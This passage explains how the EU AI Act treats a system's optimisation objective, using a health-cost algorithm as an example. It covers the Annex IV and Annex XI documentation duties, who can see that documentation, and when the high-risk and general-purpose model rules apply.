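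The Act's main requirement for the objective is documentation. Under Annex IV, a system's technical documentation must describe "what the system is designed to optimise for", the main design choices and the reasons for them. The Act sets no separate standard for the objective, although its general duty to manage risks could cover a badly chosen target.

A developer of a system like the health-cost algorithm could have complete, accurate and representative billing data and still predict the wrong thing. A regulator might argue that bills are not "relevant" data for a system whose purpose is to find sick patients. The duty to write down assumptions would probably be more useful, because the developer would have to state that cost stands in for need. This duty is the closest the Act comes to requiring a check of construct validity.

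General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have separate rules. Annex XI requires their developers to document "what the model is designed to optimise for" and to provide information about the training data. The EU's AI Office and national authorities can request this documentation, but the public has no right to see it. Companies that build products on a model receive a shorter set of documents, which covers the training data but doesn't have to state the objective. Developers must also publish a summary of their training content, but they don't have to publish an equivalent for the objective. The documentation for high-risk systems also goes to authorities, and in some cases to an outside body that assesses the system before sale.

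The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. An amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

How much the authorities learn will depend on how specific the answers are. A chatbot developer could truthfully write that the model is designed to optimise predicted human preferences. The authority would still not know whether those preferences came from experts who checked the chatbot's responses or from users who clicked a thumbs-up.
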